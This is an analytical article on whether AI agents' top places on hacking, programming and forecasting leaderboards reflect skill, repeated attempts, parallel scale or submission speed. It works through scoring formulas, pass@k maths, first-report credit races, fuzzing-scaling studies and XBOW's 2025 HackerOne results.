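# Do AI agents' results in open competitions show capability, or scale and speed?

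## What a place on a leaderboard measures

An open competition is a contest or ranking that outsiders may enter, with shared problems and stated scoring rules. Companies use open competitions to find security flaws in their software, universities use them to identify strong student programmers, and forecasting sites use them to learn whose forecasts to trust. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents began to finish near the top of such rankings. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can work through many steps, such as reading a web page, writing and running a script, and trying something else after checking the output. In June 2025, XBOW announced in *The Road to Top 1* that its agent led the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws. HACKBOX (2026), another vendor, claimed first place on the same platform for the last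 quarter of 2025.

Suppose, then, that an agent ranks first. What has anyone learned about it? Perhaps it solves problems that defeat most experts. But the same place could go to an agent of middling skill that tries a thousand targets while each human rival tries ten, or to one that finds the same flaws as everybody else and reports them an hour sooner. (A target is any one thing to solve or search: a web application, a contest problem, a forecasting question.)

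### What competes

A language model cannot enter a hacking contest by itself. It needs a scaffold, the software around the model, which provides prompts, tools, memory, sub-agents and checks on results. Many engineers call this a "harness" instead. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "harness" for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. For reading a ranking, "scaffold" can cover both. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

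The scaffold can be elaborate. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes the usual parts of a hacking agent: a planner that keeps a list of hypotheses, executors that run commands in isolated environments, a verifier that checks whether the evidence supports the claimed result, and a memory of what has already failed. Some systems run several models on one challenge at once and pass useful discoveries between them.

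These factors can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026), as summarised by Shapira, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 200 old hacking challenges. The model solved 52% of them in Kali, a version of Linux that comes with security tools, and 42.5% in a matched setup on ordinary Ubuntu Linux. A rank therefore applies to a model in a specific scaffold, and the same model may rank differently in another.

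### Five kinds of competition

In a bug bounty, a company pays or credits outsiders for reporting security flaws. HackerOne's *Reputation* gives 7 points for a report that the company accepts and adds 10 to 50 depending on how the payment compares with the programme's average. It gives at most 2 points for a duplicate, meaning a report of a flaw that someone else has already reported, and takes away 5 for a report that does not apply.

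A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a hacking contest in which each solved challenge yields a secret string that proves the solution. Organisers often let a challenge lose value as more teams solve it. In CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, the documentation of a widely known CTF platform, the rule amounts to

value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves ÷ decay)²

where "decay" is the number of solves at which the value reaches its minimum. With an initial value of 500, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 20, a challenge is worth 400 points after ten solves and 100 after twenty. The drop applies to everyone, including the teams that solved the challenge early, so under this rule an early solve earns no lasting bonus. Its advantage lies in the tiebreak: CTFd places the team that got there sooner on top.

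Programming contests set algorithmic problems and check the solutions automatically. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) ranks teams at its World Finals by the number of problems solved, then by least total time. Each rejected attempt at a problem the team eventually solves adds 20 penalty minutes, unless the program failed to compile.

On a machine-learning leaderboard, competitors submit predictions for a set of test data. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes a common arrangement in which a public score covers part of the data during the contest. The final ranking is based on the hidden remainder and counts only a fixed number of submissions, which each competitor selects.

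Entrants in forecasting tournaments give probabilities for future events. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's rank on the site depends on a weighted sum of "peer scores". Each peer score compares a forecast with all the other forecasts on the same question, and an unanswered question adds zero.

### Capability, scale and speed

Capability, or skill, is a competitor's chance of solving a target of a given difficulty within stated limits on time, attempts and money. Scale is how many targets the competitor tries, and how many attempts or parallel copies it uses on each. Speed is how long the competitor takes to make a valid submission after a target opens, including any human review.

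The budget in the definition of capability is easy to leave out, but without it, the claim that an agent can solve a challenge is not definitely true or false. Meta tested its Muse Spark 1.1 model on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTF challenges. According to Shapira's account, the agent solved 92.9% of the challenges when it had one attempt at each and 97.0% when any of ten attempts could count. Results kept improving as the allowance for each attempt grew towards a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The median solve took about 20,000 tokens, while the hardest challenges that the agent solved took roughly 240,000 to 360,000. If each attempt were capped at 100,000 tokens, the same model would probably fail most of those hard challenges.

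Public rankings differ in how much of this they disclose. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports cost beside accuracy and marks the "Pareto frontier", the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without losing on the other. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, gives every agent five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Its leaderboard held 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds when the data for *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) were collected, but it does not track the cost of each run in as much detail as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that an overall success rate can hide both cost and unreliability.

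A team can also be faster without being more capable. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in benchmarks by the training company Hack The Box, teams of people working with AI solved challenges faster, but the top all-human team solved more of them. Some organisers deliberately combine speed and capability in one score. EC-Council's *Challenge Scoring System* describes its contest's points as a reward for "both skill and speed", which is reasonable for a game but makes it hard to measure either one from the points.

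### How the three enter a score

One formula shows where each of them acts:

expected score = sum, over the targets tried, of (chance of a valid solution within the budget) × (chance of being credited for it) × (points)

A more capable agent is more likely to find a valid solution to a target of a given difficulty, and it can also solve harder targets, which usually carry more points. Speed mainly affects the chance that a valid solution earns credit. In its ranking of outside security researchers, Microsoft gives full points to the first report of a flaw, half to the first duplicate and none to a third report, so the same correct finding can earn 180, 90 or 0 points depending on when it arrives. In a contest with a fixed closing time, a fast agent also gets through more targets.

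Scale can raise a score in two ways, which is much of the reason scores are hard to interpret. The score is a sum over targets, so trying more targets can add to it. Making more attempts on each target, or running more copies of the agent on it, raises the chance of a valid solution, which also depends on the agent's capability. An observer who sees only that an agent solved a target can't tell whether it made one strong attempt or got lucky once in fifty.

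Some invented numbers show how completely a total can conceal its origin:

| Hypothetical agent | Targets tried | Chance of a valid solution | Valid findings expected | Chance of credit | Points each | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, on hard targets | 40 | 25% | 10 | 90% | 50 | 450 |
| Wide-ranging, on ordinary targets | 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 60% | 10 | 450 |
| Fast, on easy targets | 100 | 50% | 50 | 90% | 10 | 450 |

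If the fast agent slowed down until rivals beat it to most of its findings, cutting its chance of credit to 30%, its score would drop to 150 even though it would still find the same 50 flaws.

The formula needs small changes for some competitions. Where wrong answers lose points, as on HackerOne, it must subtract the expected penalties. A machine-learning contest often has a single target and a graded score, so the sum has one term and scale helps through repeated submissions. Forecasts are also graded, so on Metaculus the expected peer score replaces the chance of a solution times its points. Forecasting early matters there because the site averages each score over the question's whole lifetime, counting the period before the first forecast as zero.

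Metaculus also shows that a platform can partly separate volume from accuracy. *Metaculus Introduces New Forecast Scores, New Leaderboard* describes a "Baseline Accuracy" ranking, which sums scores over many questions and so rewards people who make many forecasts, and a separate "Peer Accuracy" ranking, which measures performance against other forecasters.

### Luck, and the people around the agent

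Knowing every contestant's expected score would not be enough to determine the ranking, because contestants are ranked on their actual scores, which depend partly on luck. Luck plays an unusually large part in forecasting. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. A contestant whose typical error was five percentage points smaller than another's had about a 75% chance of getting the better score. But the winner of the whole tournament was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

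Near-perfect forecasters all give almost the same answers and so receive almost the same score. Less accurate contestants give answers scattered around theirs. Most of them score worse as a result, but in a field of 300, a few happen to err in the direction of the actual outcome on question after question, and one of those few wins. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, better forecasters won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. His model assumes that contestants err independently, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. It should be much weaker where errors seldom help, as in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, where a wrong flag earns no points.

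Scale can also give a competitor more chances to get a lucky score. In *Will there be a hidden private test set*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning contest site DrivenData, a participant learned that the organisers would automatically count each competitor's best submission on the hidden data. The participant objected that submitting more would then raise the chance of winning, even if the submissions differed only in their random starting point. The reply pointed to a cap of three submissions a day, which limits the advantage but does not remove it.

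A tiebreak may decide the order of the top teams. At the BSidesSF 2026 hacking contest, Veria Labs placed first among 688 teams with an agent that, by its developers' account, solved all 52 challenges. Shapira points out that sixteen teams finished with the same maximum score, so the points do not separate the winner from the other fifteen.

An agent's rank may also depend on human work. People may choose the targets, which affects which findings can add to the score and how many points they earn, and may review the output to remove invalid reports before they lower the score. XBOW calls its agent fully autonomous, with "no human input". In the same account, the company describes some manual curation to work out which sites each programme allowed it to test, a purpose-built system for picking out promising targets, and a security team that reviewed findings before submission to comply with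 HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The claims are compatible if "autonomous" refers only to the search for flaws, but the rank also reflects the curation, target selection and review. Experts interviewed for CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* stressed that running such a system still takes some human intervention.

### Who is asking

The three agents in the table have equal scores, but they would find 10, 75 and 50 valid flaws, at different levels of difficulty. How much these differences matter depends on what a reader wants from the ranking.

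To judge how hard a problem AI can solve, a reader needs to know how likely it is to find a valid solution at each level of difficulty, on a stated budget. That requires a list of all the targets tried, including the failures. HackerOne's reputation points depend only on reports, so sites that an agent searched without finding anything don't affect them. The difficulty of the bugs also matters a good deal, and CyberScoop reported that some observers thought XBOW had built up its total from low-impact bugs and would struggle with complex ones.

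Novelty and credit may matter less to someone estimating what an attacker could do. Shapira argues that cheap use of known techniques at scale can extend an attacker's reach even when no single step is new. An attacker also doesn't need credit for finding a flaw, and can exploit one that another researcher reported yesterday until the owner fixes it. The useful measure for this estimate is the number of exploitable flaws found per dollar and per day, including those that someone else found first.

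In *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), the chief executive of the security vendor FireCompass inferred from the agent's rankings that attackers with a very small investment could match the world's top hackers. The rankings are weak evidence for this, since they came from several leaderboards, including one for newcomers, and the budget included human oversight. The company's counts are more informative. Of 150 reports in the main three months, programmes accepted 19, and another 58 described real flaws that somebody else had already reported. Leaderboards give little or no credit for those 58, but an attacker could have used any that were still unfixed, so up to 77 findings were potentially usable.

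A buyer needs to know what an agent will find on their own systems, how many false alarms their staff will have to read, and what it will cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) separates "model evaluation", which helps researchers learn what improves accuracy, from "downstream evaluation", which helps a customer choose a product. For customers, the paper recommends publishing token counts as well as dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the bill when prices change. The total an agent earns across thousands of other companies' websites is weak evidence of how it will perform on the buyer's own. An agent that wins by being first also loses that advantage when nobody else is searching.

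## How attempts, parallel copies and first-come credit turn into a score

### Breadth

An agent that finds a flaw in 2% of the targets it searches will collect about 200 findings from 10,000 targets. An expert who finds a flaw in 40% of targets, but has time to search only 25, will collect about 10. A ranking that adds up findings puts the agent far ahead, although the expert is 20 times as likely to find something on any given target. The expert would have to search 500 targets to match the agent's total.

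The two rates are comparable only if the expert and the agent tried similar sites. If the expert picked 25 promising sites while the agent tried every site available, part of the gap comes from the choice of sites.

Attempting many targets also removes much of the luck. If results on different targets are independent, the agent's count will usually land between about 170 and 230, while the expert's could easily be 5 or 15. The agent's total will therefore be similar every season, which can look like consistent skill.

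People can search widely too. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* describes an assembly-line process for human bug-finding teams and offers evidence that a breadth-first approach made them more effective. An agent can take the same approach much further.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

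pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.05 of succeeding, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and fifty give about 92%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows that this chance can never exceed k times p, where k is the number of attempts. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance on each attempt therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of succeeding in fifty attempts.

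Competitions contain problems of varying difficulty, so *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines pass@k for a whole set as the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. Two agents with the same first-attempt score can therefore differ widely after many attempts. For example, if agent A has a 5% chance on every problem, and agent B has a 50% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest, each solves an average of 5% of the set on the first attempt. After fifty attempts at each problem, A has solved about 92% of the set and B only 10%.

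When agent B fails an attempt, the estimated chance that its next attempt will succeed falls, because the problem is more likely to be one B cannot solve. After one failure on a randomly chosen problem, that chance drops from 5% to 2.6%, and after five failures it is about 0.2%. Attempts by one model are correlated in this sense even when every run starts afresh. All the copies share the same training, prompt and tools, so a technique that one copy lacks is probably missing from all of them.

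Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiments on repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. They generated up to 10,000 solutions per problem in mathematics, formal proof and programming, and up to 250 per issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%. Five attempts at every issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt at each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

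Yet 56% after 250 attempts is far less than the simple formula predicts. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 25 attempts would have solved almost 99% of them. The starkest case was CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. A small Google model, Gemma-2B, went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, while all eight Pythia models stayed at zero.

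Models have improved greatly since then, but the pattern persists in more recent work. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran ten small, inexpensive models four times each over 95 publicly disclosed security flaws. The models received the source code and the names of the relevant files, but no description of the flaw. Four passes found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass. Based on the paper's averages, one pass found roughly 36% of the flaws and four passes found 53%. If every flaw had a 36% chance of being found on each pass, four passes would have found about 83%. When the models also received a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none.

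Simecek and colleagues also found that one pass by each of four different models would be expected to find 68 flaws, against 65 for four passes by the best model. The gap is small and the analysis exploratory, but the result is what we would expect if a model tends to repeat its own failures and other models share only some of them. The researchers work for AISLE, a security company whose own AI systems first found all 95 flaws. The set therefore excludes any flaws those systems could not find, so the share that the tested models cannot find is probably larger among all real flaws than in this set.

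Sometimes the scaffold limits what repeated attempts can find. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a set of rules picks out suspicious places in the code for an agent to examine. Ten identical runs on a version of Pillow, an image-processing library, kept producing new findings, though the gain from each extra run fell quickly. But only five of the 21 vulnerabilities later found in Pillow ever reached the agent as candidates, so rerunning the agent would not have found the other 16.

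### The shape of the curve

Suppose an agent solves 40% of a problem set within ten attempts. It might have a 5% chance on every problem, or it might solve 40% of the problems almost every time and the rest never. With one attempt per problem, an agent of the first kind would solve 5% and one of the second kind about 40%. With 100 attempts, the first would solve 99% and the second still 40%. A graph of pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, therefore shows more than the score at any single k. A steep climb indicates many problems with a small but real chance of success, while a flat line indicates that more attempts won't solve the remaining problems.

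Real curves often lie between these extremes. *More Bang for the Buck* shows that when the distribution of p follows a power law near zero, the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where α depends on how common the hardest problems are. Halving the unsolved share then takes four times as many attempts if α = 0.5 and sixteen times as many if α = 0.25.

Brown and colleagues found that, on a given task, models from the same family produced curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis of attempts. Within a family, then, a stronger model behaved much like a weaker one given a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts, which makes it hard to tell capability from scale. The equivalence breaks down where p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero, as happened with the Pythia models.

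Curves can also cross, which makes the ranking depend on k. *Bank-World* (2026) gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Grok completed 80% of the tasks at least once, Gemini 76% and Opus 68%. But Opus completed 24% of them on all eight attempts, against 4% for Grok and none for Gemini. Opus would therefore have come last in a contest that counts any success, but first for a bank that needs the job done every time. The gap between first and last on the "at least once" measure is only three tasks, so the reversal needs confirmation on a larger set.

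Extrapolating from a few attempts to many can be inaccurate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) checked such forecasts against 10,000 real samples per problem and found that the standard fitting methods have statistical flaws that make them less accurate, especially when data are scarce. For example, a problem with no successes in ten attempts might have a success rate of 3% per attempt or of zero, and these rates lead to very different results over 1,000 attempts.

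More attempts help only if something can pick out the correct one. In a capture-the-flag contest, checking for the secret string does this perfectly. Without such a check, the benefit can disappear. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct school-competition mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the share answered correctly rose by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports that majority voting in vulnerability detection gained little or nothing beyond 4 to 16 parallel queries.

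Extra runs can mainly add to the work of checking results. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had models scan the same JavaScript code five times. Of the flaws they reported that were also found by the security company Snyk's own scanner, 85% appeared in all five runs. About half of their other reports appeared in only one run. Some of those may be real flaws, but somebody has to check them. Penalties such as those of the ICPC and HackerOne also discourage guessing, and the informatics olympiad limits submissions.

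### Races for credit

Where only the first valid report counts, an agent's score depends on how often it gets there before everyone else. The simplest model gives each searcher a constant chance per unit of time of finding a given flaw, so that discovery times follow an exponential distribution. Let the agent's rate be a per day and a human rival's rate h per day, which means average waits of 1/a and 1/h days. The agent finds the flaw at time t with probability density a·e^(−at), and the rival is still searching at that moment with probability e^(−ht). Adding up over all possible times gives

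chance that the agent is first = ∫ a·e^(−at) · e^(−ht) dt = a/(a + h)

With a = 2 and h = 1, the agent comes first 67% of the time.

Now let the agent's reports wait d days before submission, as they do when people check them first (XBOW's team did this, and FireCompass had a review queue). The agent gets credit only if the rival is still searching at time t + d, so

credited share = a/(a + h) · e^(−hd)

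A one-day delay in the agent's reports cuts its share of the credit from 67% to about 25%. The agent finds the same flaws at the same times, but someone judging it only by its credited reports would think it had lost almost two-thirds of its ability. People also need time to write up their reports, so only the difference in delay matters. If the human takes a day longer than the agent to submit a flaw after finding it, the agent's share rises to about 95%.

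The agent's share falls as more rivals compete. With n rivals who each work at rate h, the term h in the formula becomes nh. The table shows the agent's share when the agent and each rival take one day on average to find a given flaw.

| Equally fast rivals | No delay | Delay of 2.4 hours | Delay of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 3 | 25% | 19% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 10% | 4.1% | 0.001% |

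Even without a delay, the agent's share falls from 1/2 to 1/10 as the number of rivals rises from one to nine. When there are many rivals, a short wait for review can take away more than half of what remains. Partial credit reduces this loss. Under a half-credit rule like Microsoft's, the one-day delay in the original example would cut the agent's average from 83% of the available points to 62%.

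Delay doesn't reduce an agent's credit for a flaw that no rival would ever find, because h is then zero. A slow but very capable agent therefore loses credit for easy findings but not for hard ones. Rivals built on other language models may also tend to find the same easy flaws. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 open-source projects and compared their reports with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. If all nine runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found one of these bugs, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too, compared with 5% if none of the nine did.

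The constant rates are a simplification. Searchers probably find shallow flaws soon after a target opens and then slow down, in which case an early delay loses more credit than the formula suggests. The model also treats a as a property of the agent, although paying for more copies can raise it. If each copy needs five days on average to find a flaw, ten independent copies will produce a first discovery in half a day on average, which is the rate a = 2 used above. An agent that appears fast in a submission log may therefore be many slower copies running in parallel.

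### Finding the same bugs faster, and finding new ones

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much extra machines help in an older kind of automated search. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. In the largest group, 263 programs each received four six-hour runs. Another 25, each with a known vulnerability, received twenty six-hour runs.

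Böhme and Falk simulated the larger machine counts by arithmetic. For 512 machines, they divided their recorded time stamps by 512, as if a single fuzzer had produced inputs 512 times as fast. This assumes that machines share every useful discovery instantly and without overhead, so a real cluster would do worse.

On these assumptions, adding machines greatly shortens the time needed to find the same bugs. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to reach 166 crashing runs among the 263 programs, and 512 machines took less than a minute. But each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so finding more of them required exponentially more machines. A straight line fitted to the number of additional vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation. In Böhme and Falk's example, a company finds five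 new critical bugs by using 100 times as many machines. An attacker who then used 100 times as many again should expect to find at most five more.

The explanation is pass@k in another form. If a random input triggers bug i with probability p_i, the expected number of distinct bugs after n inputs is

S(n) = sum over all bugs of [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Each bug is very unlikely to turn up until n approaches 1/p_i, and very likely to have turned up soon after. If the bugs' probabilities are spread over many orders of magnitude, with a few common bugs and a long tail of rare ones, each doubling of n makes about the same number of additional bugs likely to be found. This doesn't hold if all bugs are equally hard to find, or if only one is left.

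There were also exceptions in the experiments. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the program than eight did, by one measure. On the library libxml2, coverage jumped unexpectedly late in a long run, then began a second phase of steady growth. Security researchers who discussed the paper with Böhme and Falk objected more broadly that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed. A better fuzzer, such as one that knows the grammar of valid inputs, can trigger a rare bug far more often, which counts here as a gain in capability.

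### Does this carry over to AI agents?

Unlike a simple fuzzer, a language-model agent can read the code, form a hypothesis and avoid repeating what it has already reported. It may still face diminishing returns, and that seems to depend on whether the extra effort goes into fresh runs or into one long search.

Paina and colleagues provide the best evidence on fresh runs. One run of GPT-5.6 Luna over the 20 projects produced about 2,640 distinct findings, five runs produced 5,689 and ten produced 7,472. Returns clearly diminished, but the last doubling still added more findings than the average earlier one, so growth was faster than Böhme and Falk's rule implies. The statistical model that fitted best has a stable core of recurring findings and an endless tail of rare ones. Over many runs, the number of distinct findings grows roughly as the number of runs to the power 0.26 or 0.29, depending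 on the model. At that rate, doubling the findings takes about 11 to 14 times as many runs, so the number of runs needed grows steeply but not exponentially.

But a finding isn't necessarily a bug. A project has a finite number of real bugs, so if the findings never stop, a growing share must eventually be false. Findings may already be increasing faster than real bugs found. Five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 together produced almost twice as many distinct findings as one run, but the share of the maintainers' bugs found rose only from 15.9% to 26.7%. These were ordinary software bugs, and security flaws might behave differently.

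Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tested long searches. Seven models each examined 12 components of the Windows kernel without access to the source code, with a budget of 3 million output tokens per component. For every claimed bug, the agent had to supply a program that crashed the system. An automated judge reran the program on fresh machines and merged duplicates. Three of the models found the following numbers of new bugs in each successive million tokens per component:

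| Model | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

If discoveries grew with the logarithm of effort, the third million tokens should have produced about 60% as many new bugs as the second million. Grok and DeepSeek found fewer than that. Grok submitted 12 reports in its final million tokens, and one described a new bug. Sol, by contrast, nearly doubled its yield.

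Sol's late surge is the strongest evidence against applying the fuzzing result directly to AI agents, but it comes from a single search per component. Kim and colleagues repeated Sol's searches up to 2 million tokens. The repeat searches averaged 46 bugs after the first million and 70 after the second, close to the original run, but nobody repeated the third million. Also, 99 of Sol's 116 bugs were in three components that all read disk images. Perhaps Sol learned how such code tends to fail and then found many related bugs, which an agent that starts from scratch each time can't do, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

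Hybrid systems vary as well. *FunFuzz* (2026) compared fuzzers on the GCC compiler over the same 24 hours. FunFuzz, which uses a language model to guide the search, kept finding new failures throughout, while Fuzz4All levelled off earlier. So the fuzzing result seems to hold in a weaker form for repeated fresh runs and for some models in long searches. It does not reliably predict how the strongest agents will perform with a larger budget.

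### What each explanation predicts

Scale, speed and capability can produce the same total score, but they should look different in a full record of targets, attempts and times. The table describes an agent that differs from an ordinary rival in only one of these respects.

| What the agent has more of | Difficulty of the targets it solves | Rate per target | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | The same mix as the rival, in larger numbers | Unchanged, or lower once the promising targets run out | Unchanged on each target |
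| Attempts or copies per target | Extends to moderately hard targets, but not to those with p near zero | Higher per target, unchanged per attempt | Shorter if the copies run in parallel |
| Speed | The same as the rival, given enough time | Unchanged for valid findings, higher for credited ones | Shorter on easy and hard targets alike |
| Capability | Includes hard targets that the rival fails on with the same budget | Higher with the same budget, especially on hard targets | Often shorter, but not necessarily on easy targets |

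Suppose the rival's chance per attempt is 50% on easy problems, 5% on medium ones and 0.01% on hard ones. An agent of the same skill with fifty attempts at each problem would solve nearly all the easy problems, 92% of the medium ones and 0.5% of the hard ones. An equally skilled but faster agent with one attempt at each would solve the same share as the rival, only sooner. If an agent solved 20% of the hard problems on its first attempt, the rival would need about 2,200 attempts at each to match it. First-attempt success on hard problems is therefore the clearest sign of capability, provided the agent hasn't already seen the solutions.

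Solving times are harder to interpret, since parallel copies, faster hardware and better judgement all shorten them. A generous deadline with no bonus for early answers helps to separate speed from capability. It removes the advantage of an agent that is merely fast, but a capable agent still leads on problems that others never solve.

The difficulty of the problems solved can also mislead when the number of attempts is unknown. *SoK* (2026), a review by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Université Grenoble Alpes, found that severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code were discovered several times more often in 2026 than before. This could mean that AI agents now solve problems that defeated earlier searchers, or that cheap agents are rereading a lot of old code that nobody had examined closely for years.

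Experiments with a fixed budget can rule out some of these explanations. In the Windows study, GPT-6 Sol and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used the same scaffold and token budget, and ran almost the same number of commands and tests on the target machines, about 13,300 for Sol and 12,600 for GLM. Sol found 116 distinct bugs and GLM found 13. The numbers of commands and tests were too close to explain that gap, and credit for reporting first can't explain it either, because the judge scored each model separately.

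## XBOW's first place on HackerOne: what a volume-based ranking shows

HackerOne doesn't limit how many targets competitors may search or how much computing power they may use, so its rankings don't compare them on a fixed budget. But XBOW published the outcomes of its HackerOne reports, and HackerOne publishes its scoring rules, so readers can work out roughly how the agent came first in 2025.

On 24 June 2025, XBOW announced that its AI agent led HackerOne's US ranking. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed that no company's AI product had topped that ranking before, according to *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Star. TechSpot put the agent's score nearly 25% above that of its closest human competitor. The US ranking includes only hackers who choose to list the United States as their country, as HackerOne's *Leaderboards* explains,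 so the global ranking is a harder test. In August, XBOW's head of security, Waisman, announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that the agent had also come first in the global ranking for the second quarter of the year.

### What happened to the reports

XBOW says that it submitted nearly 1,060 findings. Its breakdown, published with the US result, adds up to 1,044:

| Status | Reports | Share | Effect on reputation |
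|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved (the programme fixed the flaw) | 130 | 12% | +7, plus points for any bounty |
| Triaged (the programme accepted the report) | 303 | 29% | +7, but provisional |
| New | 33 | 3% | None yet |
| Pending review | 125 | 12% | None yet |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% | Usually +2 or 0 |
| Informative (true, but the programme sees no need to act) | 209 | 20% | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% | −5, or 0 if the sender withdrew it |

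Programmes had therefore accepted 433 reports, or about 41%. In the same account, XBOW writes that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real issue. This contradicts its own table, which shows that programmes had not yet decided on 158 reports and that another 245 ended as informative or not applicable. Even if every duplicate described a real flaw, the confirmed total would be 641, or 61%.

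XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, made a more defensible claim when he told CyberScoop that every bug reported to HackerOne had been validated. This could refer to the company's own checks before filing. He put the agent's false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

Some of the rejected reports probably also described real flaws. XBOW says that many of those marked "informative" went to programmes that exclude certain flaws, such as those in third-party software. Acceptance also varied greatly between programmes. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter counted 22 valid reports among 24 closed ones for Walt Disney, but only 3 among 43 for AT&T. Others suggested that experts may have left more easy flaws at Disney, which pays no bounties, or that AT&T's longer list of exclusions explains the difference. The counts fit either explanation, and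 under both, an agent's overall acceptance rate depends partly on where it sends its reports.

XBOW also gives severity ratings for the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. One third of these 885 reports were rated high or critical. Only 591 reports were either accepted (433) or undecided (158), so at least about 290 of the rated reports must have ended as duplicates, informative or not applicable. The severity of the flaws that programmes accepted is therefore unknown.

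### How reports turn into reputation

A HackerOne account starts with 100 reputation points. HackerOne then changes the total as follows:

1. When a programme accepts a report, the sender gains 7 points. If the programme later closes the report in any state other than "resolved", HackerOne takes the 7 points back.
2. If the programme pays a bounty, HackerOne compares it with the programme's average. A bounty at least one standard deviation above the average earns 50 points, and any other above-average bounty earns 25. A bounty at the average or up to one standard deviation below it earns 15, and a smaller one earns 10.
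3. A duplicate earns 2 points if its sender filed it before the original report became public, or nothing if the programme had already fixed the flaw by then. A duplicate of a resolved report that is already public costs 5 points.
4. A report that the programme marks "not applicable" costs 5 points, and spam costs 10.

Reports marked "informative" earn no points, nor do reports that the sender withdraws as not applicable, duplicates of the sender's own reports, or reports sent to an "Essential VDP". A VDP (vulnerability disclosure programme) is a channel through which a company accepts reports, usually without paying for them.

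Bounty points depend on how a bounty compares with what the same programme usually pays, so a larger bounty can earn fewer points. Suppose one programme pays $200 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and another pays $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,500. A $300 bounty from the first earns 50 points, while a $3,000 bounty from the second earns 10.

XBOW's 433 accepted reports would earn up to 433 × 7 = 3,031 points, not counting bounties. An expert with 20 resolved reports, each with a top-level bounty, would earn 20 × (7 + 50) = 1,140 points. The expert would need 54 such reports to pass XBOW's total, even if all 433 reports described the most minor flaws that a programme accepts.

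XBOW would lose few points for mistakes by comparison. Its 245 informative and not-applicable reports could have lowered its score by at most 180 points, and probably lowered it by much less, since XBOW's team withdrew most of the 36 not-applicable reports itself. Under these rules, a competitor can submit many findings that a programme may not care about with little effect on its score, as long as the findings are true.

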